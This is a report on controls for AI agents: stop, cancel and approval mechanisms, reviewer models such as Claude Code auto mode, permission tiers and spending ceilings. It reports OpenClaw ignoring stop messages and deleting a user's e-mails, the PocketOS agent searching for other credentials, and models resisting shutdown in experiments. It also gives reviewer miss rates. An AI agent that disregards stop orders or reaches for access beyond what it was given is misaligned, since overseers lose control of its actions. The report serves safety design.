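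Finally, a stop control must be safe to release. Cloudflare's dashboard failed a second time in November, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed it. Agents can create the same kind of surge when they restart. If a company halts a refund agent that handles thirty $60 requests a minute, 3,600 refunds worth $216,000 will be waiting after two hours. Releasing them together could overload the payment system, and a human clerk may already have paid some of those customers. The company should restart the agent slowly and check each waiting refund again before paying it.

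### When a change cannot wait

Both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages began with security work. Security teams can fairly object to gradual rollout because attackers can use every minute of delay. The November file came from a system that produced a new version every five minutes to keep up with hostile bots. With a 15-minute rollout, every server would work from older data, but new versions would still arrive every five minutes because releases can overlap.

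The December case supports the objection less than it seems to. The urgent protection was the larger reading limit, which Cloudflare was already releasing gradually. The change that went everywhere at once turned off a tool that had no effect on customers, so waiting would have done very little harm. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

A rough calculation can show when a security fix should go to all servers at once. Suppose a gradual rollout puts the fix on 1 percent of servers for five minutes, 10 percent for the next five and 50 percent for five more, before it reaches the rest. The delay is equivalent to leaving every server unprotected for about 12 minutes. Suppose also that one in 100 instant rollouts causes a total outage of 25 minutes, an average of 0.25 minutes per fix. Gradual rollout is then better only if a minute of total outage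 does at least 48 times as much harm as a minute with no server protected. That is likely when few attackers are using the weakness yet. It is much less likely when an attack is already emptying customers' accounts, and in that case the security team is right to act at once.

The speed of a change should also depend on how many agents it affects. Operators should revoke one agent's stolen key immediately, because a mistake would stop only that agent. A new rule for every agent in the company can break all of them at once, so it should normally go out in stages, even when it is urgent.

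## A test of the pause, cancel and timeout controls in agent software

Google and Cloudflare built their own emergency switches, but a company that runs agents usually relies on those in its agent framework, a library of ready-made code for connecting a model to tools. Frameworks typically have functions that pause an agent until a person approves an action, cancel the agent, or stop waiting for it after a deadline. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested these functions in six frameworks and published the results in July 2026 as the preprint *Stop Means Stop*. In every framework, at least one action took effect that an operator would have expected the software to prevent.

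### Four guarantees and how Khan tested them

Khan sets out four things that an operator would reasonably expect, where a "gated" action is one that the operator means to control, such as a refund:

1. No gated action happens while the agent is waiting for a person's decision.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. An agent that resumes after a pause does not repeat an action it has already taken.
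4. Nothing the agent was doing takes effect after the software reports a cancellation or a timeout.

No framework has a formal specification that includes all of these guarantees. Khan infers them from the functions' names and documentation, so he describes a failure as a mismatch with what operators expect and lets each framework's maintainers decide whether it is a bug.

Each test is a small program with one control, one or two actions and no language model. Without a model, the program does the same thing every time, so any failure comes from the framework. Each action writes a line to a log at its commit point, so an agent fails the test if it sends a refund during a pause, but not if it only prepares one. Khan decided what would count as a failure before he ran each program.

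| Framework | Parallel action waits during a pause | Resuming repeats nothing | Nothing lands after a cancellation | Nothing lands after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Fails | Fails | Fails for tools in threads | Fails |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Passes | Fails for tools in threads | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Passes | Fails for tools in threads | Passes |
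| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Passes | Fails for tools in threads | Passes, and refuses deadlines it cannot enforce |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Fails for tools in threads | Reports the timeout only after the late action lands |

The table has no column for the second guarantee because that guarantee fails wherever the first one does. In those cases, the person rejects an action that has already happened. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in deadline for a whole run, so Khan tested them with the programming language's own timer.

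### An action that finishes during the pause

Suppose the agent responds to the customer with the broken lamp by requesting two actions at once, a $60 refund and a replacement lamp. The framework runs the requests in parallel and pauses only the replacement, which needs a supervisor's approval. The refund goes out before the supervisor sees that the customer has already claimed twice for the same lamp and rejects the replacement.

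A quicker supervisor could not have prevented this, because in Khan's tests the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anything that could deliver a decision. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause, while all 363 actions after the approval waited for it.

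The finding does not show that approval gates fail in general. In LangGraph, an action waits if the developer places it after the approval, and the company in this example could put both the refund and the replacement there. Arguably, a refund below the approval limit should also go ahead whatever happens to the lamp. Khan agrees that unrelated work should continue during a pause, and looking up an order certainly should. But a supervisor who sees that the agent has "paused" will probably think the whole case is on hold, so the company has to decide whether an approval covers one action or the whole case and build the workflow to match.

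### A step that runs twice

A supervisor may take hours to answer, so a framework saves the agent's progress and continues later. According to LangChain's documentation, its LangGraph framework restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code in that step before the pause runs again.

Suppose a single step pays the $60 refund and then asks a supervisor whether to add a voucher. When the supervisor answers, the step restarts and pays another $60. If the step asked three questions in turn, each answer would restart it, and the customer would receive four refunds, or $240.

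LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them into a step of their own, or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. It also recommends rechecking prices, stock and policy after a long pause. For a refund, the agent should check whether a clerk has paid the customer in the meantime.

This behaviour is documented, but it still causes trouble. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu describes steps whose opening code should run exactly once so that a person can check the work. This would require splitting each step in two, which Setu calls "ceremony forced by the runtime". The frameworks from OpenAI, Microsoft and LlamaIndex passed this test because they keep a record of completed work, so the extra effort comes from LangGraph's design, not from pausing itself.

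### Work that outlives a cancellation or deadline

Suppose a manager cancels the agent one second after it starts the refund. The refund tool is running in a thread, a separate line of work inside the program. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so the framework stops waiting for it and reports the run as cancelled. The thread keeps running and sends the refund two seconds later.

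A timeout can fail in the same way. The software gives up on a slow payment after ten seconds and reports a timeout, but the thread keeps running and completes the payment at twelve seconds. If a clerk sees the timeout and pays the customer by hand, the customer is paid twice, receiving $120 in total.

Whether a cancellation works depends on details that the manager can't see. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan found that the same kind of tool stopped cleanly if its developer had written it as asynchronous code, which regularly hands control back to the framework. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code kept running. OpenAI's framework has a good safe default. It rejects a deadline for a tool that it cannot interrupt, so the developer finds out about the problem while building the agent.

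Some of this had not changed by November. *Airlock* compares frameworks and lists a newer version of OpenAI's that still does not stop tools written as ordinary, non-asynchronous code. It lists no stop or cancel function for CrewAI, although CrewAI now lets developers run a check before each tool call. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, operators must cancel tasks one at a time, and the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation succeeds.

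*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar fault in the software around a coding agent. The researchers pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program, during a 30-second command. The result "aborted before completion" appeared at once, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its full effect. A model that receives this false result may request the action again. Conversely, when a stop closed a waiting approval request, the model received the message "denied, do not retry", so a valid refund might never go out even though nobody had refused it.

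The paper compares two ways for software to detect a stop request. Checking once per step adds little overhead but lets a tool start after the stop, which checking before every tool starts prevents. Neither method can stop a tool that is already running. The software can accurately report an action still in progress only as "unconfirmed". If that action is a refund, someone then has to ask the payment company whether it went through before anyone retries it or pays by hand.

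### How often the faults are likely to matter

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single author, Khan, who also designed the repair it recommends. His small programs show that a fault can happen in a particular version of a framework, but they don't measure how often it happens in a company. He did not test agent services that run only on a vendor's servers, and he has no figures from live deployments.

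LangChain's documentation confirms the repeated step, and *Airlock* and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* support the finding about cancellation. The finding about the parallel action has less support. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, five of them about parallel approvals, but no user described an action going through while they were still deciding.

He measured how often models request the combination of actions that leads to this fault. On ten tasks he wrote, GPT-4o requested this combination in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the controlled tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the fault. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18 percent.

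The rates were much lower on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models made 71 sets of requests that included a controlled action. None combined that action with a simple lookup, a combination Khan's own tasks had encouraged. The models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

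A lookup that runs during a pause harms nobody, however, so how often a model requests two changes at once matters more. GPT-4o did this in 9 of its 52 sets on the benchmark, and Claude never did. The benchmark's own solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks, so the opportunity is common. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more often or less. A company that relies on its model to act one step at a time should check this again whenever it changes models. It could instead set its software to run one action at a time, which would make the agent slower but would not depend on the model.

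### A separate gate for every action

Khan's repair is a small program called SoundGate, which runs outside the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it must submit the action to the gate and wait for permission. The gate identifies each action by the agent's run and by a key, a name that stays the same if the agent tries again. It then makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
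2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the new request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

With the gate in place, the lamp refund would be held along with the replacement if the company had marked it as needing approval. If the supervisor rejected it, no later attempt could send it. If a restarted step submitted the refund again, the gate would detect the repeated key and block the request. After a cancellation, the leftover thread could keep running, but the gate would block its request too. When Khan repeated his tests with the gate, it blocked every failure he had found, including all 215 in the live runs.

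If the key is only the order number, a customer who returns two items from one order will get only the first refund, because the gate will treat the second as a duplicate. That error is at least visible. If the software creates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot detect repeats, and the customer may be paid twice. A key made from the order, the item and the claim would avoid both problems.

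Duplicate prevention can also leave a customer without a refund. If the gate releases a refund and the connection drops before the request reaches the payment company, the gate blocks another attempt because it has already recorded the release. Some payment companies, including Stripe, accept a separate key with each request to identify duplicates. If the refund tool sends the same key with every attempt at a given refund, staff can repeat an unconfirmed refund without paying twice.

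The gate adds very little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes a record) and at most 3.3. A version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase the record of past refunds, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The gate refused none of the 20 legitimate writes in those conversations, but 20 is too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

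All of this works only if every action goes through the gate, as Khan states. The code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but someone must find and connect every tool that can change something. A forgotten tool bypasses the gate without warning. The PocketOS agent would have bypassed it too, because it sent its own request to Railway instead of using a tool that its developers had provided. Khan's answer is to restrict the agent's network access to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time it runs.

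If the gate goes down, the agent's tools must refuse to act, so customers wait for their refunds until someone restarts the gate. Khan found in testing that an early version could release the same held action twice, and he fixed this. The gate cannot stop or reverse a refund that it has already released.

### The same tests on Temporal

A company could instead build its agent on a workflow engine, which is software for running long processes reliably. Khan ran his tests on a well-known one, Temporal, and only one of the faults disappeared. Temporal did not repeat the refund that LangGraph had paid twice. It records the result of each completed action, so a restarted process reads that result instead of repeating the action.

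The other results were much like those of the agent frameworks. A parallel action took effect while the process waited for approval, although Khan does not count this against Temporal, whose documentation does not imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Cancellation worked only for actions that send heartbeats, regular signals that they are still running. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that an action receives a cancellation request only through its heartbeats. Even then, its code can keep running despite the request, and the rest of the process may continue without waiting for it to stop. A refund tool that makes one short call to a payment company may well send no heartbeat.

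A timeout can lead to a duplicate refund. According to Temporal's *Activity Timeouts*, the service may retry an action when its heartbeats stop arriving, depending on its retry settings. If the first attempt is only slow, both attempts could pay the refund. Khan turned retries off to keep them from affecting his results, but a company that wants reliable payments will probably leave them on, in which case it needs the payment company to prevent duplicates. He found that SoundGate worked with Temporal without changes, so a company can use both.

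Khan recommends an engine of this kind for new agents. To use one with an existing agent, the company would have to rewrite the agent's control flow, which is much more work than adding a gate.

### Products that document a stop control

Many companies buy a finished agent and never see the framework underneath. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to pause or stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

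Some platforms that companies use to build their own agents offered only a way to stop every agent at once or to withdraw the deployed agent. A support manager who suspects one refund agent would also have to halt the agents that answer delivery questions. That gives the manager a reason to wait for more evidence while losses grow, just as Knight's staff had a reason not to disconnect a router that also carried valid orders.

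Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the products, so a product without a documented stop may still have one. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figure of 20 may overstate how many products have an effective stop, because a documented stop button may do no more than the cancel functions that Khan tested. Before buying an agent, a company should ask the vendor what happens to an action that is already running when someone presses the button, and then try the button during a slow action in a test account.

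### Stopping an agent by chat message

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by sending it messages. The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home, and she messaged it from her phone. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026). Yue then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

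The real inbox was too large for the model's context, the amount of text it can work from at one time, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier text to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this process, known as compaction. Yue says her instruction disappeared during it. The agent then started deleting e-mails.

At 6:00 p.m. the Meta AI director asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini, and the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

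Accounts of the damage differ. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at more than 200 e-mails, while Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete e-mails. Nearly all of this information comes from Yue's own posts. Her explanation is plausible, but she was not certain of it. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and wondered whether she had missed one.

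A stop sent as a chat message has the same weakness as Lemkin's written freeze on Replit, and it may also arrive late. Some agents read new messages only after they finish a series of tool calls, so Yue's messages may have waited in a queue while the deletions continued. Even if the model receives a stop message and obeys it, a later compaction can remove that message too.

Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model's output, but Yue had to be at the computer to do it. A better design would let her press stop on her phone and have a separate program on the Mac mini end the agent's process, without passing the request to the model. She would also need a way to cut off the agent's access to her mail account in case the Mac mini stopped responding. Some models have not complied with shutdown in experiments, but that cannot explain any of the faults in Khan's small programs,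 which contained no model.

Afterwards the agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but the next compaction could remove that promise too. A mail credential that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox whatever the context contained.

The weeks of success with the test inbox were weak evidence because that inbox was too small to trigger a compaction. A more useful test would have used a copy of the full inbox and included an attempt to stop the agent from the phone partway through a long series of deletions.

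## Which actions an agent may take without asking

Yue had told her agent to wait for her permission before doing anything. Even when software enforces such a rule perfectly, the user gets a stream of prompts about mostly harmless actions and learns to approve them without reading them. An agent that never asks removes the check altogether. Two designs from 2026 fall between these extremes. In Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, a second model answers most of the prompts. A design for agents that manage servers instead uses fixed rules based on the type of action and where it takes place.

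### How carefully people read prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they did disagree when a question seemed worth reading. Many had also stopped using the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

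Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

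Fatigue could explain that decline, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been the ones who click quickly. The gap between people and auto mode is harder to interpret because the testers had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects, and because Anthropic sells the product that did better. An engineer protecting her own company's database would probably be more careful. But even if she caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, she would still approve more than half of them.

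Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

People also supervise less closely as they gain experience. Anthropic's February study, which found that most tool calls involved a person and few were irreversible, also found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approving each action with watching the agent work. Someone watching can stop a series of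 small mistakes partway through, but can't stop a single deletion in time.

### What auto mode allows, reviews and refuses

Auto mode handles an action in one of three ways:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do narrow commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the review.
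2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later in version control.
3. Everything else goes to a second model, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The second model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information and reasons at length before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad command sound reasonable, or the contents of files and web pages, which might include an attacker's instructions.

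Under auto mode's default rules, of which there are more than twenty, the model should refuse actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, deploying to production and sending internal data outside the company, unless an exception applies or the user has clearly authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent met an authentication error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Auto mode is meant to block such a search, but PocketOS's agent was running in Cursor, so auto mode could not stop it.

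When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead.

### The reviewer's two error rates

A reviewing model can refuse a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. In Anthropic's tests, the model wrongly refused 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It allowed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Because that second sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent.

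On its own, the quick first stage would have missed only 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions, but it wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. In a session of 200 harmless calls, that would mean 17 wrong refusals instead of about one. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in return for fewer interruptions.

When the model misses a destructive command, the command runs at once without human review. The model misses 17 percent of dangerous attempts, so the risk depends on how often agents make them. If a company's agents attempt four destructive commands in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 53 percent. The company still needs the protections that would have saved PocketOS, such as a narrower credential or a separate backup. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

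In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Vague requests also cause trouble for the agents. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. A later benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), tested five combinations of agent and model on vague operations requests. Of the runs in which an agent acted, between 56 and 68 percent changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended.

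The same model may also decide the same case differently on different runs. Cursor, which has built a similar reviewer, ran its test cases repeatedly to find the ones with inconsistent decisions, and usually traced the inconsistency to unclear instructions.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that from version 2.1.283 interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. The second model therefore replaces the prompts for users who never change their settings. If a downloaded project's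 settings specify auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting but then uses its built-in default instead of the user's own choice. Because that default is now auto mode, a user who had chosen manual prompts could still lose them.

Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the reviewing model must refuse even if the user asks for them. By default they cover sending code or secrets outside the company. A person who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own hard denies, and deleting production data would be a sensible one. But a hard deny is weaker than a credential without permission to delete, because the model still has to recognise that a command belongs in the category.

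Some customers keep tighter limits for their most sensitive work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks every call himself.

### Commands that look harmless

Auto mode's reviewer reads a command without running it, but the same command can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, with different build instructions, it also deletes the source code and its history.

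Their alternative, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command there with network access switched off. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. In one test, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Caper recorded that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

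Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with hidden harm of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that used the same command. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and 7.8 percent under Caper, which wrongly blocked only 1 percent of the harmless tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8 percent under auto mode and 6.7 percent under Caper. The auto mode runs used Claude Code's own software but other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so they do not measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The results still support judging a command by its effects when a company can safely try the command first.

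Many business actions cannot be tried this way, because restoring a snapshot cannot recall a password that has left the company or a refund that the payment company has accepted. Caper avoids this problem by blocking the network, but a refund tool needs the network to issue refunds.

### Four tiers across three environments

Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs server software across many machines. It assumes that an attacker may have taken complete control of the agent, so every limit sits outside the model. Fixed rules decide whether the agent has to ask:

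| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, such as viewing logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and accepts the draft |
| Change, such as restarting a program | Automatic | Someone receives a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

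An agent without permission to change a production system can still do useful work on it by proposing changes. The agent drafts an edit to the files that describe the system, a person accepts it, and separate software applies it. That software also keeps earlier versions, so the company can restore one.

The rules check the details of a request as well as its type. Going from three running copies of a program to five is routine, but going to zero takes the program offline, so the rules block any request for zero copies.

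A company that adopts the design should test its rules against the table, because the paper's sample rules are stricter than the table is. One blocks agents from deleting programs in any environment. Another blocks restarts in development and staging, which the table allows. The stricter rules are safer, but an engineer who finds the agent blocked in development may loosen a rule too far.

### Approval for one exact call

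When an agent asks to change a production system, a gateway between the agent and its tools holds the request. An engineer sees who started the task, the agent's reason, the exact details of the request and a preview of the change. The gateway also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the tool's name and the details. The approval is valid only for that hash, which changes if the request changes, so an agent with approval to shut down a test server could not use that approval on a production database.

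The approval also expires. If an engineer approves a restart at 10:00 and the approval lasts 15 minutes, the agent cannot use it that evening, when the system may have changed. All this depends on the gate holding the action until someone approves it, which the frameworks in Khan's tests did not always do.

However, identical requests have identical hashes, and the design does not say that an approval works only once, so an agent stuck in a loop might repeat an approved restart until the approval expires. Limiting each approval to one use would prevent this.

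The preview has limits too. Kubernetes restarts a program by changing a timestamp in its settings, so the preview of a restart would show the engineer one changed line, but not how many customers are using the program or whether the restart will help.

### Budgets and circuit breakers

Narasimha gives each agent a budget for tool calls, changes within a set period, model use and spending. These budgets limit the agent even when its work is going well. The design also has a circuit breaker that trips on signs of trouble, which are repeated failed repairs of the same program, repeated refusals, or a change that does not improve the measurement that triggered the alert.

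Auto mode's halt after three or twenty refusals is also a circuit breaker. If wrong refusals are random and affect 0.4 percent of calls, an agent doing only harmless work would make about 5,000 calls before reaching twenty refusals. A much earlier halt probably means that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or that the reviewer keeps misunderstanding the task. Counting refusals can't catch a dangerous command that the reviewer allowed, but Narasimha's check on the original measurement can catch it if the harm shows up in that measurement.

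*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network, with a separate breaker for each type of fault. If too many repairs of one type fail within a set period, the agent loses some of its authority over that type but continues to repair the others. Another breaker can restrict the whole system to giving advice. Because a false alarm in one category does little harm, engineers can make these breakers sensitive.

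The right threshold depends on how often a healthy agent's repairs fail. Suppose 5 percent do. A breaker that trips on a single failure in ten repairs would have a 40 percent chance of tripping on a healthy agent. Requiring three failures in ten would cut that chance to about 1 percent, and the breaker would still have about a 95 percent chance of catching an agent whose failure rate had risen to 50 percent. But at least three repairs will have failed by the time it trips, which a company can usually tolerate for restarts but not for deletions.

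### A repair that makes things worse

Narasimha's example of a runaway agent is one that keeps restarting a program whose errors come from a database elsewhere. With some invented figures, the failed repair would go through the design like this:

1. An alert reports that 8 percent of payments at the checkout are failing. One agent, with permission only to read, summarises the logs for a second agent, which requests a restart of the checkout program.
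2. The gateway holds the request because it would change production. An engineer approves this restart, and the approval lasts 15 minutes.
3. Kubernetes checks the request against its own rules, in case the gateway has made a mistake, and restarts the program.
4. All the restarted copies reconnect to the struggling database at once, and failures rise to 12 percent.
5. The breaker compares the failure rate before and after the restart, and trips.
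6. The agent requests the same restart again. The earlier approval still matches, but the gateway refuses because the breaker has tripped, and it passes the incident to the engineer.

The engineer now knows that a restart made the problem worse, which suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. In development, where restarts need no approval, only the budget and the breaker would end the loop.

Someone must choose how long the breaker waits before it compares the two rates. A program may produce errors for a minute or two after a successful restart, so a breaker that checks too soon would interrupt good repairs. Narasimha suggests no waiting time and has not yet measured how well the design works. He also accepts that rules cannot determine whether a permitted restart is wise, and that sending more of these decisions to people brings back approval fatigue.

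### Letting agents act alone when they can undo the action

Another way to cut the number of prompts is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies this rule to a system that helps security teams respond to intruders. The system can gather information freely, and it can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent has checked the evidence. A person must approve irreversible steps. The system must also write a script to undo each action it proposes, and it first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid cutting off something that everyone depends on.

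Writing the undo script beforehand is a good test of whether an action is reversible. But the paper's own labels show that the term is hard to apply. The paper labels disconnecting a computer from the network as irreversible, although a technician can reconnect it, and ending a user's live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. The first label seems to reflect how disruptive the action is. The paper also says in one place that a person must click to approve every infrastructure change, which contradicts its automatic second tier. Its experiments measured how well and how quickly the system detects intruders, but not whether the undo scripts work.

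Malik goes further and requires every action by the network agents to be reversible. The paper, whose only author works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports "zero critical incidents" in production. This is the author's own claim, with no outside audit, and the paper doesn't define a critical incident or give the number of actions the agents took. The number matters because no incidents in 300 actions would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1 percent, while none in 300,000 would suggest a rate below about one in 100,000. More generally, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change systems.

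### An e-mail, a price and a restart

A sent e-mail is irreversible but usually harmless. If a support agent sends 400 replies a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, that takes more than three hours a day, and the person will soon stop reading them. At Garner Health, one of the customers in Vorwerck's article, the platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve e-mails or chat messages. That suits an engineer who sends a few messages a day, but it would defeat the purpose of a support agent.

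The content of a message and the number of recipients are better guides to whether an agent should ask before sending it. A support agent could reply without approval to a customer who has written in, if the reply uses only that customer's order details. It should ask before writing to a thousand customers or attaching a file. Holding each message for ten minutes would allow it to be cancelled, but this helps only if a person or a program checks it during that time.

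Whether an agent must ask before changing a price should depend more on the size of the change than on whether someone can reverse it. Anyone can restore the old price in seconds, but customers may already have bought at the wrong one. Suppose an agent lists a $600 laptop at $60, and 15 people a minute order it for 20 minutes. If the company honours those 300 orders, it loses $162,000 compared with selling at the right price. If the software refused any cut of more than 10 percent without approval, the lowest price the agent could set alone would be $540, and the same 300 orders would cost the company $18,000.

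**A restart at peak hours** leaves the program as it was, so a rule based on reversibility would allow it. The harm comes from work the system can't do during the restart, and the amount depends on the time of day. Suppose a service runs on ten servers that are 30 percent busy at night and 90 percent busy at noon. If the agent restarts two of them at night, the load on the other eight rises to about 38 percent. At noon, those eight would need to run at about 113 percent of capacity, so some customers' requests would fail.

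Before it acts, Malik's system confirms that the remaining equipment can carry the load and that no other repair under way would add to the strain. With the same check, the agent could restart one of ten servers at noon, because the other nine would have just enough capacity for the load. A cautious company would require some spare capacity, so the agent would have to ask first.

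## Limits on what an agent may refund or spend

A refund or purchase has a stated amount, unlike a server restart, so software can check it against a limit before any money moves. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes such a limit for agents that deal with customers and calls it bounded action authority.

### A ceiling for each action

Under the proposal, an agent may carry out an action alone only if:

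v(a) ≤ κ(s)

Here, a is the action and v(a) is its value, such as the amount of a refund; s is the agent, and κ(s) is the agent's ceiling in its current setting. With a ceiling of $100, the agent itself pays the $60 refund for the broken lamp but passes a $150 refund request to a person. The rule sends larger requests to a person because refusing them outright would harm customers with good claims.

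The ceiling applies however confident the model is. Aldridge and Krawciw also want a switch that halts an agent when signals inside the model indicate low confidence, but a model can misread a customer's request with high confidence, and the ceiling still limits the damage when that happens. They want someone outside the team that builds the agent to set and review the ceiling, because a team judged on how smoothly the agent handles conversations has a reason to prefer a high one.

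A $100 ceiling would still allow a $90 refund on a $60 lamp, so the software should also compare each refund with what the customer paid. It should apply the ceiling to the total refunded on an order, because otherwise the agent could pay a $180 refund in two halves without asking anyone.

Aldridge and Krawciw recommend lower ceilings for agents that act without a person and for actions that are hard to undo. This is sensible, but their risk score works against it. It is a weighted average of four ratings from 1 to 3, and they suggest making these controls mandatory at 2.5. They rate a customer-facing agent only 1 or 2 for reversibility because its commitments are hard to retract. This lowers the agent's risk score when it should raise it. With equal weights, such an agent scores at most 2.25, so the controls designed for it would not be mandatory. A company that uses the score should first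 reverse the reversibility scale, so that actions that are harder to undo get higher ratings.

The paper tests other parts of its framework on synthetic data, but not the ceilings.

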